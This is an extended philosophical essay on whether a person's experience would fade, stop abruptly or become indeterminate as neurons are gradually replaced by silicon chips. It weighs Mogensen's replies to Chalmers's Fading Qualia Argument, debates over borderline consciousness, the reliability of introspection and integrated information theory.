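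There is evidence that the brain behaves in this cliff-like way. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent and colleagues (2021) report that activity grows nonlinearly in the first 200 milliseconds of the brain's response to a stimulus, but does not yet split into two kinds of response. Activity across the brain splits later, and they take this split to separate conscious from unconscious processing. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) also use a bifurcation to explain the activity that accompanies conscious access.

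These findings make it easier to believe that experience can begin or end abruptly, but they don't support a sudden stop in the replacement series. The split is in the brain's activity, and Joe's activity would split whenever Dave's did, in the same direction.

### A sentence in fading pencil

Mogensen defends a sudden stop without relying on any special equation. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil again and again down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence, it still describes the socks as bright yellow.

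Philosophers call the writing the vehicle and what it represents the content. Experiences have content too. When Dave sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, his experience represents something yellow and triangular, though presumably the experience itself is neither. Mogensen suggests that in the replacement series the vehicle of Dave's experience gradually degrades while its content stays the same. Eventually one more small replacement leaves no vehicle, and a vivid experience of the game disappears. He argues that this need not be mysterious, because, as the pencil example shows, content can stay intact until its vehicle is gone.

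Mogensen uses an idea about introspection known as transparency to explain why Joe isn't badly wrong about his experience if it is degraded. When Mogensen tries to attend to his experience of a blue sky, he ends up attending to the blue of the sky. On the strong version of the idea, we can never be directly aware of anything about an experience except what it represents. Mogensen needs only the weak version, on which such awareness is rare or difficult. Joe judges that he is seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, and his experience does represent them as bright red and yellow. He misses only the condition of the vehicle, which people are bad at detecting.

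Some experiences fit this account less well than others. Someone who takes off her glasses notices at once that her vision is blurred, and she doesn't think the room has become blurry. One could answer that the content of her experience has changed, because it now represents less detail. Headaches are harder to explain. If the decay of the vehicle makes Joe's headache hurt less, he is wrong about something that people usually notice easily. If the headache hurts just as much until the end, the decay makes no difference to how anything feels, and it is unclear why further decay should abolish the feeling. Mogensen could reply that a faint sentence means the same as a bold one, but rubbing it out completely still abolishes the meaning.

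Another weakness of the comparison with faint writing is that pressing more lightly leaves less graphite on the paper, whereas the signals in Joe's brain are no weaker than in Dave's. A closer comparison would be going over the pencilled letters one at a time in ink and rubbing out the pencil as we go. The pencilled sentence would be gone at the end, but the page would still have a legible sentence about yellow socks. Mogensen allows that an unconscious vehicle with a similar content might take over in Robot. That would be a loss of experience only if a conscious vehicle has to consist of neurons, as a pencilled sentence has to consist of graphite. The analogy shows that someone who already holds a biological view can make sense of a sudden stop, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that the change from neurons to chips is like fading rather than inking over.

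### An exact line that nobody can find

Mogensen offers this defence mainly to epistemicists, who think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. "Brain" is plainly a vague word when we apply it to a mixture of neurons and chips. If epistemicism is true, there is nevertheless a particular replacement at which the system stops being a brain. So if a conscious experience just is a certain kind of brain activity, as water is liquid H₂O, experience must stop there too. (Supervaluationists can borrow the defence, since on their theory it is true that experience stops at some step, though not true of any particular step.)

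On this view, a sudden stop does not require a strange law of nature. No law specifies the crucial neuron, just as no law fixes how many grains make a heap. Mogensen concludes that epistemicists who think consciousness requires a brain need not be embarrassed by a sudden stop, because they already believe that one neuron can make the difference between a brain and something else.

A sharp cutoff is easier to accept for heaps than for consciousness. The 5,000th grain may decide whether a pile counts as a heap, but it hardly changes the pile. When experience ends, a throbbing headache ends with it, and it would be very strange if that depended on how English speakers use the word "brain".

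An epistemicist can answer that our use of the word only determines which property we are talking about, and that the headache is there or not whatever we call things. But many other properties differ only slightly from that one. One requires at least 50 billion living neurons, another requires 50 billion and one, and so on. It would be a remarkable coincidence if experience were identical to the property that "brain activity" happens to pick out. If it is identical to one of the others, nothing seems to explain why it is that one. The epistemicist can say that an identity needs no explanation and that she never promised to find the line. Her position is consistent, but the identity is still arbitrary in the way that Chalmers objected to in a law of nature.

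## Could it be indeterminate whether a half-replaced brain is conscious?

Epistemicists must accept that the system stops being a brain at one exact replacement. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that any vague word has such an exact boundary, and Mogensen wrote his main reply to the Fading Qualia Argument for them. According to this reply, for a stretch in the middle of the replacement series, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the patient is conscious. Consciousness then doesn't dim, and there is no particular step at which it stops.

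### From bronze to gold

Mogensen starts from the biological theory described above, on which an experience is a kind of brain activity. He adds evidence that conscious experience involves activity across the whole brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which distant groups of neurons synchronise and jointly represent a single scene. (Dehaene does not think only neurons could do this, and he sees no reason a simulation would not be conscious.) From there, Mogensen's reply has four steps.

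1. Dave's experience of the basketball game, E, is a particular whole-brain pattern of neural activity, N. Any experience determinately different from E is a different whole-brain pattern.
2. Replacement changes what the pattern is made of but not its form. So if a system in the series has any such pattern of brain activity, it has N.
3. "Brain activity" is a vague term. There is no exact amount of neural tissue that a mixture of neurons and chips must contain before its activity counts as brain activity.
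4. So in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether the system has N, and therefore indeterminate whether it has E. But it is determinate throughout that the system has no other experience.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace the bronze with gold, one imperceptibly small piece at a time, keeping the statue's shape, until no bronze is left. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else there.

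The table applies the reply to five systems. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Neurons replaced | Has Dave's experience | Has some other experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dave) | Determinately yes | Determinately no |
| 10% | Determinately yes | Determinately no |
| 50% (Joe) | Indeterminate | Determinately no |
| 90% | Determinately no | Determinately no |
| All (Robot) | Determinately no | Determinately no |

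A system is conscious only if it has Dave's experience or some other experience, so it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious. The table does not include Chalmers's Joe, who sees tepid pink and believes it is bright red.

Supervaluationists can test the reply by considering different ways of making "brain activity" precise. If brain activity requires at least 40% of the components to be neurons, Joe has Dave's experience, and he is right about what he sees when he says that the uniforms are bright red. If it requires 60%, Joe has no experience to be mistaken about. In neither case is Joe a conscious subject who is badly mistaken about his experience. Mogensen can therefore accept the introspection premise as Chalmers states it, which is the main attraction of the reply.

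Joe will still insist that he is conscious, although this is not determinately true. Mogensen sees no problem here, because anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot insists otherwise. The evidence for the introspection premise does not count against this either, because we have no uncontroversial borderline case to show us what such a subject would believe.

The reply also allows something to decline gradually. Suppose that the acceptable cut-offs for "brain activity" lie evenly between 20% and 80% neurons. If n% of the neurons remain, and n is between 20 and 80, then the share of cut-offs on which the system still has brain activity is

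(n − 20)/60

Some supervaluationists treat this share as a degree of truth. "This system has Dave's experience" is then true to degree 0.75 when 65% of the neurons remain, 0.5 when 50% remain and 0.25 when 35% remain. With 10^11 neurons, each replacement in this range lowers the degree by about 1.7 × 10^-11. A degree of 0.5 means that half of the acceptable cut-offs count Joe as having an experience in which the colours are fully bright, not that the colours look half as bright.

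This distinguishes the reply from a 2006 proposal by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom suggests that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but that there is less of it, as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen objects that Bostrom still has to say what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot is conscious. If it preserves the quality only until the last step, a vivid experience still stops suddenly.

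### Is some step the last?

On the usual supervaluationist theory, the sentence "some system has Dave's experience and the next one does not" is true because every acceptable way of making "brain activity" precise puts a cut-off somewhere in the series. But different ways put the cut-off in different places, so there is no particular pair of neighbouring systems that it falls between on all of them. In the example above, only about one cut-off in 60 billion falls between two given neighbours in the middle range.

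Supervaluationism has an awkward implication, because it seems to make true exactly what Chalmers finds incredible, that one small replacement ends a vivid experience. But it also implies that some grain is the last one a heap can lose and still be a heap, and supervaluationists have come to accept that. No law of nature has to pick out the crucial neuron, just as none has to pick out the epistemicist's exact line. For readers who are still worried, Mogensen offers his comparison with ever fainter handwriting.

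Other theories of degrees give a different result. On one common version, an "and" sentence is as true as its less true part, and a "some" sentence is as true as its truest instance. Halfway through the middle range, "this system has the experience" and "the next one lacks it" are both true to degree 0.5. So the claim that this particular system is the last to have the experience is also true to degree 0.5, which looks far too high when the next step replaces an arbitrary neuron out of 100 billion. The claim that some system is the last is likewise only half true.

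A similar problem arises at the edge of the middle range. A particular replacement at which Dave's experience stopped being determinate would seem as arbitrary as one at which it stopped altogether. The standard answer is that "determinately" is itself vague. Someone who accepts degrees of truth can add that very little changes at that point, since the degree of truth falls only from 1 to just below 1. This answer works for bronze statues, but whether it works for experience depends on whether it can be indeterminate that someone is having an experience.

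### Replacing the visual neurons first

The discussion so far has not specified which neurons are replaced first. Mogensen considers what happens if the surgeons begin by replacing only the neurons that encode visual information, and all of them. If experience is brain activity, we would expect the patient to lose his visual experience but still hear the crowd and feel the headache. Because his functional organisation is unchanged, he would go on describing the red and yellow uniforms with complete confidence. He would then be determinately conscious but badly wrong about his experience, and the Fading Qualia Argument would again count against the biological theory.

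To avoid this, Mogensen assumes neural holism. On this view, the brain activity that encodes sounds or pains produces experience only as part of an overarching pattern that combines information from many regions. So the patient's hearing does not depend only on his auditory neurons. He has all of Dave's experience, including the visual part, if the whole mixture of neurons and chips has the right kind of activity, and none of it otherwise. If it is indeterminate whether the activity is of the right kind, it is also indeterminate whether he hears anything.

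Mogensen explains why this does not imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex also have no experience. A blind person's remaining brain regions form a whole-brain pattern that lacks visual information but consists entirely of neural activity. In the patient with the chips, visual information still contributes to the whole-brain pattern, but chips carry it.

Holism has some surprising results, however. Suppose that silicon replaces the visual neurons, and that these are few enough for the whole still to count determinately as brain activity. The patient then determinately sees bright red, even though every component that encodes colour is silicon. A defender of the biological theory who adopts holism therefore has to accept that silicon can contribute to visual experience as long as enough of the whole system is still made of neurons.

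A second result is harder to accept. Suppose two people have lost their visual cortex. The first receives no treatment and determinately hears the crowd. The second receives a silicon visual cortex so large that it is indeterminate whether the activity of the whole system is brain activity. Neural holism then implies that it is indeterminate whether she hears anything, although nobody has touched the neurons she hears with. If engineers connected enough additional silicon to her brain, she would determinately hear nothing.

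One could answer that her remaining neurons still form a smaller, conscious pattern. But the same would then be true of the patient whose visual neurons the surgeons replaced. He would hear the crowd, see nothing and insist that he saw everything, which holism was supposed to prevent. The comparison with the statue does not help, because a bronze arm is still bronze when the rest of the statue is gold.

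### The whole before the parts

Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism. At any moment a person has a total experience that includes everything she is seeing, hearing and feeling. According to phenomenal holism, each part of this total experience is conscious only because it belongs to such a whole. Searle, who accepts a view of this kind, describes particular experiences as bumps or features in a unified field of consciousness.

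The derivation uses two identities that a biological theorist would naturally accept: a total experience is a whole-brain pattern of neural activity, and the parts of the experience are the parts of that pattern that encode particular sights, sounds and feelings. If the parts of the experience are conscious only as parts of a total experience, then the corresponding parts of the pattern are conscious only as parts of a whole-brain pattern.

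In Tim Bayne's version of phenomenal holism, as Mogensen reads it, the same pain could not belong to one total experience and then to another. Mogensen's version is weaker. He compares a pain to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The wave can continue in a new medium, but at every moment it is only a disturbance in some medium.

The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness. When someone hears a crowd and feels a headache at the same time, there seems to be a single experience that includes both. If experiences depended only on their own local causes, this unity would need further explanation. Bayne and Chalmers have defended holism on these grounds, and Chalmers still accepts it, with some caveats. This is awkward for Chalmers, because Mogensen's reply uses holism to defend the biological theories that Chalmers's argument was meant to undermine.

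Someone who rejects holism might prefer Victor Lamme's theory, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for introspective report, so a healthy person could have visual experiences that she cannot report. That would weaken the introspection premise. Mogensen concludes that a common reason for rejecting holism is also a reason to doubt the Fading Qualia Argument. He allows that this problem may be avoidable, since Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on local theories.

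Some of the people Mogensen wants to help can't use this reply, because they are drawn to local theories. Block, probably the best-known living defender of a biological theory, favours a local view like Lamme's, so he rejects the introspection premise instead. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen called the need for holism "the greatest weakness" of the reply. That seems right, given what holism implies about the woman with the silicon visual cortex.

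### Trying to imagine a borderline case

The reply also assumes that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Chalmers and Searle both have the intuition that there cannot, and Tye (2023) defends it at length in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, where he goes through several cases that look borderline and argues that none of them is.

Tye discusses two cases. In one, a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully taken hold, and the patient can't say whether she feels pain or only pressure. In the other, a patient turns up a morphine drip until her pain gradually becomes pleasure, and partway through, her feelings may be hard to classify. Tye points out that both patients are definitely feeling something, and that only what they feel is indeterminate.

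A third case is an experiment in which people listen for very faint sounds through headphones and are sometimes unsure whether they have heard one. Tye answers that if they are not hearing a sound, they are hearing silence, which is also an experience. He cites a 2023 study by Goh and colleagues. People judge one long sound to be longer than two short sounds with a gap between them, even when the total length is the same. The study found the same illusion with silences, which suggests that people do perceive silence.

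Tye is convincing about these cases, but they all involve people who are awake and paying attention. A deeply anaesthetised patient may not even experience silence when the headphones play nothing. If consciousness has borderline cases, we would expect to find them in the last moments before dreamless sleep, in fetuses, or in simple animals.

Tye also argues more generally that there are no borderline cases of having an experience. We can easily describe people who are borderline cases of being tall, but we can't imagine a borderline case of having an experience. He thinks we know by reflection alone that there are none, just as we know that nothing can be red and green all over. Yet the plausible physical accounts of consciousness all use vague terms. For example, one hypothesis ties consciousness to neural oscillations of about 40 cycles per second, and 40.0001 would presumably do as well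 as 40. Tye concludes that consciousness is not identical to anything these accounts describe, which leads him to his form of panpsychism.

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony tries to explain why we fail to imagine borderline cases of consciousness. As Schwitzgebel reports the argument, someone who understands a vague concept must be able to imagine a series that connects clear cases to clear non-cases through borderline ones. For "bald", we imagine men with fewer and fewer hairs. Antony thinks nothing can play the role of the hairs for "conscious". Having qualia or a point of view already implies being conscious, so a merely borderline case can't have these features. Brain structure can vary by small steps, but it isn't part of our concept of consciousness, which materialists share with people who believe in souls.

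Even if our concept of consciousness is sharp, it does not directly follow that consciousness itself is sharp. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony argues that if the concept is both sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false. Defenders of these theories can reply that the concept is sharp but incorrect. According to Schwitzgebel, Antony suggests that the concept might become graded as science advances, as the concept of life did.

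### A demand that nobody could meet

In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) agrees that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. When we try to imagine being a borderline conscious garden snail, we imagine either some faint experience or none. But he argues that the demand to imagine borderline consciousness is paradoxical, because we would have to imagine what it is like to be in a state that there is not determinately anything it is like to be in. Similarly, if we looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only determinately bald people, we would see nobody who was borderline bald, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there were no such people.

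He adds a comparison with imaginary numbers. Nobody can hold 3i pebbles, but this shows only that picturing pebbles is the wrong test for such numbers.

Another explanation comes from a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Tye's 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. Nagel suggested that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If so, trying to imagine a borderline experience would at best put us into a state that was only borderline conscious, and the attempt would be only borderline successful. The review cites Geoffrey Hall, who explores in detail how vagueness in consciousness might prevent us from definitely knowing that a case is borderline.

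These explanations greatly weaken Tye's argument. Even if consciousness is vague, nobody can imagine from the inside what a borderline case is like, so our failure to imagine one is about as likely as it would be if consciousness were sharp. The failure is therefore poor evidence for either view. Tye could insist that we simply know consciousness is sharp, but someone who shares that intuition but finds a good explanation for it has less reason to trust it.

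In reply to Antony, Schwitzgebel suggests that we may not fully grasp our own concept of consciousness. In 1500, people had only a rough idea of what gold and life were, but they could still talk about both. They may well have thought that there was a continuous range of cases between lead and gold and a sharp line between living and non-living things, when the reverse is closer to the truth.

Consciousness differs from baldness in one further way. Of two bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. It is less clear that one of two conscious experiences can be closer to not being an experience at all. Schwitzgebel answers that some other vague categories are like this too. Cars, bicycles and buses all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, although a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case.

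### What would show that a case is borderline?

Jonathan Simon (2016) gives a more elaborate argument for sharpness in *Vagueness and Zombies*. It depends on what he calls the Positive Characterization Thesis, the claim that every borderline case of a word has a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker what makes the case borderline. Among ordinary adult European men, "five feet ten" does this for "tall". For "orange", we can point to a particular shade between orange and red. A description that only says the case is borderline, such as "borderline tall", does not count.

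The other premise is that zombies are conceivable. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically and functionally just like a person, but with no experience. The premise means that nobody could deduce from a complete physical description of a creature that it is conscious. Simon then argues roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some creature is a borderline case of being conscious. Then there is a description of it that shows why.
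2. A fully competent speaker who had this description could work out that the creature was a borderline case, and therefore that it was not determinately a zombie.
3. No purely physical or functional description allows anyone to work this out, because zombies are conceivable.
4. No other kind of description does the job either.
5. So there are no borderline cases of being conscious.

Simon supports step 4 by going through the candidate descriptions. Some are merely statements that the case is borderline. Others, such as "she feels either pain or nothing, and it is vague whether she feels pain", leave us needing a further description that shows why the pain is borderline. Descriptions of someone falling asleep are compatible with experience stopping at an exact moment unknown to us. Simon admits that he has no general proof that every candidate will fail. He also allows an exception if Russellian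 monism is true. On that view, physics describes only what matter does, and consciousness depends on matter's hidden inner nature.

In one of Simon's examples, consciousness is identical to an oscillation of roughly 40 cycles per second, and some creature is a borderline case of having one. It seems to follow that the creature is a borderline case of being conscious. Simon objects that this conclusion follows from the logic of the description, whereas a real positive characterisation would use the rules for applying the word "conscious" to show why the case is borderline. Mogensen's reply has the same form, with the premises "Joe is a borderline case of having N" and "a system has E if and only if it has N".

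But Simon uses "borderline case" only for vagueness that competent speakers can be sensitive to, and he says a word can be indeterminate in other ways without being vague. Mogensen only needs it to be indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's experience. If E is N, and it is indeterminate whether Joe has N, it is hard to see how it could be determinate whether Joe has E, whatever competent speakers can work out from the word "conscious".

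Mogensen also objects, more directly, that assuming consciousness cannot have borderline cases is close to assuming that biological theories are false. It is obviously vague what counts as brain activity, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is a kind of brain activity already has a reason to think that it can have borderline cases. The objection is fair if the aim is to persuade biological theorists. Dualists don't have this reason, because they think that consciousness is something over and above brain activity. Perkins argues in a dissertation that strong forms of dualism cannot allow for borderline consciousness.

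### A graded basis

Schwitzgebel's positive case for borderline consciousness starts from scientific theories of consciousness. According to many of them, a state is conscious if the brain makes its information widely enough available, or an animal is conscious if it learns flexibly enough. Availability and flexibility come in degrees, and none of the theories gives a reason to draw an exact line at any particular degree.

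Someone who thinks the line between conscious and not conscious is always sharp might say that consciousness appears suddenly, the way water freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that freezing changes many properties of water at about the same time. If consciousness always began like this, many features of the brain should change together whenever it began, but studies of sleep, anaesthesia and development do not show this in every case. If consciousness could instead begin while the brain hardly changed, consciousness would seem to make very little difference to anything.

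Consciousness might begin suddenly, but with only a tiny amount of experience. Some creatures should then have almost no experience, and Schwitzgebel asks which ones they could be. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same applies to ants and snails. If we keep looking for a creature simple enough to have such minimal experience, we end up close to panpsychism.

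Schwitzgebel's arguments give good reason to think there are borderline cases somewhere, at least for people who reject panpsychism and think that consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes. But they don't show that Joe is one of them. On a functionalist theory, a snail and a person differ in how much information the system shares or how flexibly it learns. Dave and Joe don't differ in either respect, so a functionalist can accept all of Schwitzgebel's arguments and still hold that Joe is determinately conscious. Joe is a borderline case only if the material matters too, which is the question in dispute.

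### Is there a fact about Robot?

David Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, goes further and denies that there is any fact about whether a complete silicon duplicate is conscious. Scientists might find a physical property, P, that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. People who have P would also have a more abstract structural property, S, which a silicon duplicate could share. P and S would always occur together in ordinary human beings, so no experiment on humans could reveal which of the two is pain.

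Asking a silicon duplicate whether it feels pain would not help, because, like Robot, it will complain of pain either way. The same is true of a human patient whose brain's pain mechanisms have been replaced with a silicon device. Papineau also imagines discovering that men and women have different neural arrangements for pain that share the same computational structure. Each sex would then have the same reason to question the other's reports.

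Papineau thinks our concept of pain has never settled whether it refers to P or to S, so on his view we are not missing a hidden fact. He borrows an example from Block, in which the Inuit have a word for whale oil and then encounter a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. Their earlier use of the word need not have settled whether it applies to the new product, because they had never had to choose. Papineau says the same about the word "conscious".

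Papineau's indeterminacy differs in kind from Mogensen's, as Schwitzgebel points out. For Mogensen, Joe is like a man with thinning hair, somewhere in the middle of a scale. With whale oil, there are two possible scales, and it is unsettled which one the word refers to. On Mogensen's reply, Robot is determinately unconscious and only the middle of the series is indeterminate, whereas on Papineau's view even Robot's case is unsettled.

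Brown and Papineau's *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism* gives a general reason to expect gaps like this. People usually make a word only as precise as they need. Astronomers who believed that the stars were fixed in celestial spheres had no reason to decide whether this was part of what "star" meant until they learned that there were no such spheres. Similarly, nobody has yet met a creature with S but not P.

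Many people will feel that no decision about a word could settle whether the duplicate is suffering. Papineau replies that they feel this because they think of pain as a further property, distinct from P and S. If materialism is true, there is no such property, and someone who knows everything about the duplicate's physical make-up and structure has no further fact to discover.

Papineau also says that the duplicate "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and that only our concept is vague. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If the duplicate definitely feels some way, then it is conscious in the ordinary sense, and the question has an answer. Elsewhere Papineau speaks of different "modes of being", including those of plants and stones. If that is all he means, the duplicate's mode of being can be definite without involving any feeling. But then it remains unsettled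 whether the duplicate feels anything, which is what people found so hard to accept. Antony rejects Papineau's argument in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), and Chuanfei Chin defends a view similar to Papineau's in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (2015).

Even if Papineau is right, he still has to account for the replacement series. If "conscious" refers to a structural property, every system from Dave to Robot has it. If it refers to a physical property of human brains, Dave has it and Robot doesn't, and Chalmers can ask how it disappears. In that case, Papineau needs Mogensen's reply or some other answer to the Fading Qualia Argument.

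## Could experience fade while the person believes nothing has changed?

Suppose Joe is determinately conscious and no single replacement ends everything he feels. If Robot nevertheless feels nothing, Joe's experience must be fading. Joe must also be wrong about his experience, because he still believes the uniforms look vivid and his head is throbbing. Chalmers's argument then depends on the introspection premise, the claim that a rational, attentive, conscious subject is not massively mistaken about its own experience.

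The premise allows for ordinary mistakes. People at the optician's often can't tell which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper. But Joe is wrong about nearly everything he sees, hears and feels, and reflection would not correct him. Chalmers calls him "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience". When people we know are this wrong about their experience, we can usually find a cause, such as distraction, irrationality or brain damage. Joe has no such cause, unless the silicon itself counts.

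### Evidence from people made of neurons

A post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga compares the premise with a narrower one that covers only rational subjects who have always been made of the same kind of material as human beings. Everyone we have asked about their experience is made of that material, so the evidence fits both premises equally well. Carrying out the operation wouldn't settle which is true, since the patient would report no change either way.

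The wider premise is simpler, which is some reason to accept it. But if simplicity is the reason, we could argue from simplicity directly to organisational invariance, without using the case of Joe. Chalmers has an argument of that kind, about X-factors such as being Australian. The Fading Qualia Argument may therefore add less to that argument than it seems to.

The post also considers someone whose brain was moved into a vat last night. She is as rational as ever but massively wrong about her surroundings, because they can change while her thinking stays the same. She could be wrong about her experience in the same way unless it cannot change while her thinking stays the same, which is close to what Chalmers wants to prove.

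If we reject the premise and accept that the wrong material can make a rational being massively wrong about its experience, we need some reason to think that neurons aren't the wrong material. Natural selection doesn't provide one, because it favours creatures for what they do, and a creature that is right about its experience behaves just as a deluded isomorph would. Vacchablogga concludes only that anyone developing a theory of consciousness has a practical reason to assume the premise, since they have to trust some judgements about experience. That isn't a reason to have your mind uploaded to a computer, just as a pharmacologist's working assumption isn't a reason to take an untested drug.

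Another reply is that nobody infers her own experience from evidence about neurons. According to the post, Chalmers himself thinks a judgement about a present experience can partly consist of that experience. If so, Dave's judgement about his bright red experience contains something that Joe's lacks. This protects Dave from the sceptical doubt, but it also makes it more plausible that Joe is mistaken, because Joe no longer has the evidence that Dave has.

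### A gadget in place of the visual cortex

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff makes the stronger claim that we can know by reasoning alone that whatever preserves the causal role of a part of the brain also preserves the experience.

1. A gadget replaces your visual cortex and sends the rest of your brain exactly the impulses that the cortex would have sent.
2. The rest of your brain therefore does what it would have done anyway, and you speak, move and think as before.
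3. If the gadget could make things look different to you, you might say so.
4. But step 2 guarantees that you won't say anything different. So things can't look different.

In Zuboff's more dramatic version, a mad surgeon operates while you sleep and replaces only the left half of your visual cortex, which handles the right side of what you see. The next day you look at a page, and the left side looks normal. If the right side looked strange, or like nothing at all, the two sides would look very different to you, yet you would go on treating them as alike. He finds this absurd.

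Step 3 is the weak point. An opponent holds that what you say depends on the impulses, which are the same, and that your experience could change without affecting them. The half-and-half case makes this harder to accept, because you can compare the normal half with the other. But your brain also makes that comparison using the impulses it receives, so the case makes the argument more vivid but adds no new premise.

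Zuboff supports the step with an account of what experience is. A line drawing of a transparent cube can seem to flip, so that its back face becomes its front, though nothing on the paper changes. He suggests that the change in how the cube looks is a change in how you are ready to respond to it, for example in which face you would trace if asked to trace the front. If all experience consists in such readiness to respond, the gadget must preserve it. But an opponent of functionalism has no reason to grant that all experience does. Colour is the obvious difficulty, since it seems that two people could respond to colours in the same ways and still see them differently.

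His reply about colour draws on evolution. Suppose that the look of red depended on a chemical that made no difference to how the brain worked. Natural selection could not have put that chemical in the right places for seeing, remembering and imagining red, so our experience of colour should be disorganised. This is a good argument against a chemical that does nothing, but the chemistry that interests biological theorists does a great deal in a living brain, so selection could have organised it. Nothing fills that causal role without the chemistry until somebody builds the gadget.

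### The patient who hears himself say that he can see

Searle's patient knows that his visual experience is fading. When doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice say, out of his control, "I see a red object in front of me." If Joe were like this, his experience could fade and the introspection premise could still be true.

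Chalmers rejects this because Joe's organisation has not changed, and nothing in the processing would explain his new beliefs. The same organisation would have to produce the thought "pretty colors!" when made of neurons and "Alas!" when made of silicon.

Something a little like Searle's story does happen. Zuboff describes patients with damage between the visual cortex and the parts of the brain that control speech. Such a patient may honestly say that he is blind, or describe something that isn't there, while he uses his sight to move around and handle objects. This mismatch between speech and sight occurs because a connection is broken, and anyone can observe it. The surgeons in the replacement series break no connection. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything the brain does, Chalmers's answer succeeds, and a Joe whose experience has faded doesn't know it.

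### Is Joe malfunctioning?

In a 2023 book that Mogensen cites, Block objects that Joe's introspective processes are misfiring completely, since they present faint pink as bright red. Chalmers says that these processes work as well as Dave's because Joe and Dave are functional isomorphs. Block replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that a difference in material can never amount to a malfunction.

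"Malfunction" is ambiguous in the same way when applied to a clock carried into another time zone, which runs perfectly but shows the wrong time. Neither the clock nor Joe is malfunctioning if the word means having a faulty mechanism, but both are if it means failing to track what they are supposed to track.

The introspection premise is almost trivial on the second meaning, since it amounts only to the claim that people whose introspection tracks their experience are not massively wrong about it. It also no longer applies to Joe, so Chalmers needs the first meaning. The premise is then a substantial claim that may well be true, but all the evidence for it comes from people in whom the two meanings have always coincided. Block is therefore right that the word "pathology" can't settle the matter. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone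 found one, because something about Joe is so obviously bizarre.

Anton syndrome is a clear case of malfunction. Damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke, leaves patients blind, yet they insist that they can see. They walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there, and they may blame the lighting for their mistakes. If they have no visual experience, they are completely wrong about their own experience.

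Chalmers sets such cases aside because the patients are not fully rational. Once the processes that form beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and the patient might as well believe he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, makes no excuses and draws no strange inferences.

Chalmers is right that Anton syndrome is not a counterexample to his premise. The patients have brain damage, and their mistakes show up as soon as they try to cross a room. Some may not even be wrong about their experience, since they may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight. But "anything goes" is too quick. A patient who reasoned normally about everything except her eyesight would not be irrational in general. She would have one false belief that she couldn't give up, and we would call it a malfunction mainly because we knew that she was blind. To call Joe's belief a malfunction for a similar reason, we would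 have to know that his experience had faded, which is the question in dispute.

The syndrome is also evidence that someone can sincerely believe she is seeing when she isn't, since the belief can apparently arise even when the visual areas have stopped working. But it doesn't follow that a change of material could cause the same false belief while every part kept working.

### A theory on which experience does fade

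Integrated information theory implies that experience can fade while behaviour stays the same. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole with definite limits, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have matching features. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which uses two main measures.

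- **φ** measures how far a system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts would do if we cut it at its weakest point. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious, and the theory's name for it is a complex.
- **Φ** adds up the causal powers of the groups of parts within a complex, together with the ways in which these powers overlap. It is the theory's measure of how much consciousness the complex has.

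Both measures depend on the physical causes and effects inside a system, which can differ greatly between systems that perform the same function. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues give a toy example in which a simple computer of 117 units simulates a system of four connected units. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original, but it goes through the same sequence of states. The four units form one complex with a high Φ for their size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers used the computer to simulate another four-unit system with a quite different causal structure, the computer's own causal structure hardly changed.

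Marshall and colleagues conclude that a conventional computer would not be conscious however well it simulated a brain. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. So the theory need not conflict with Chalmers about a Robot whose chips affect one another directly, as neurons do. Even then, whether the Robot counted as conscious would depend on the chips' internal structure, because the theory also requires the units of a complex to have the right kind of causal power themselves.

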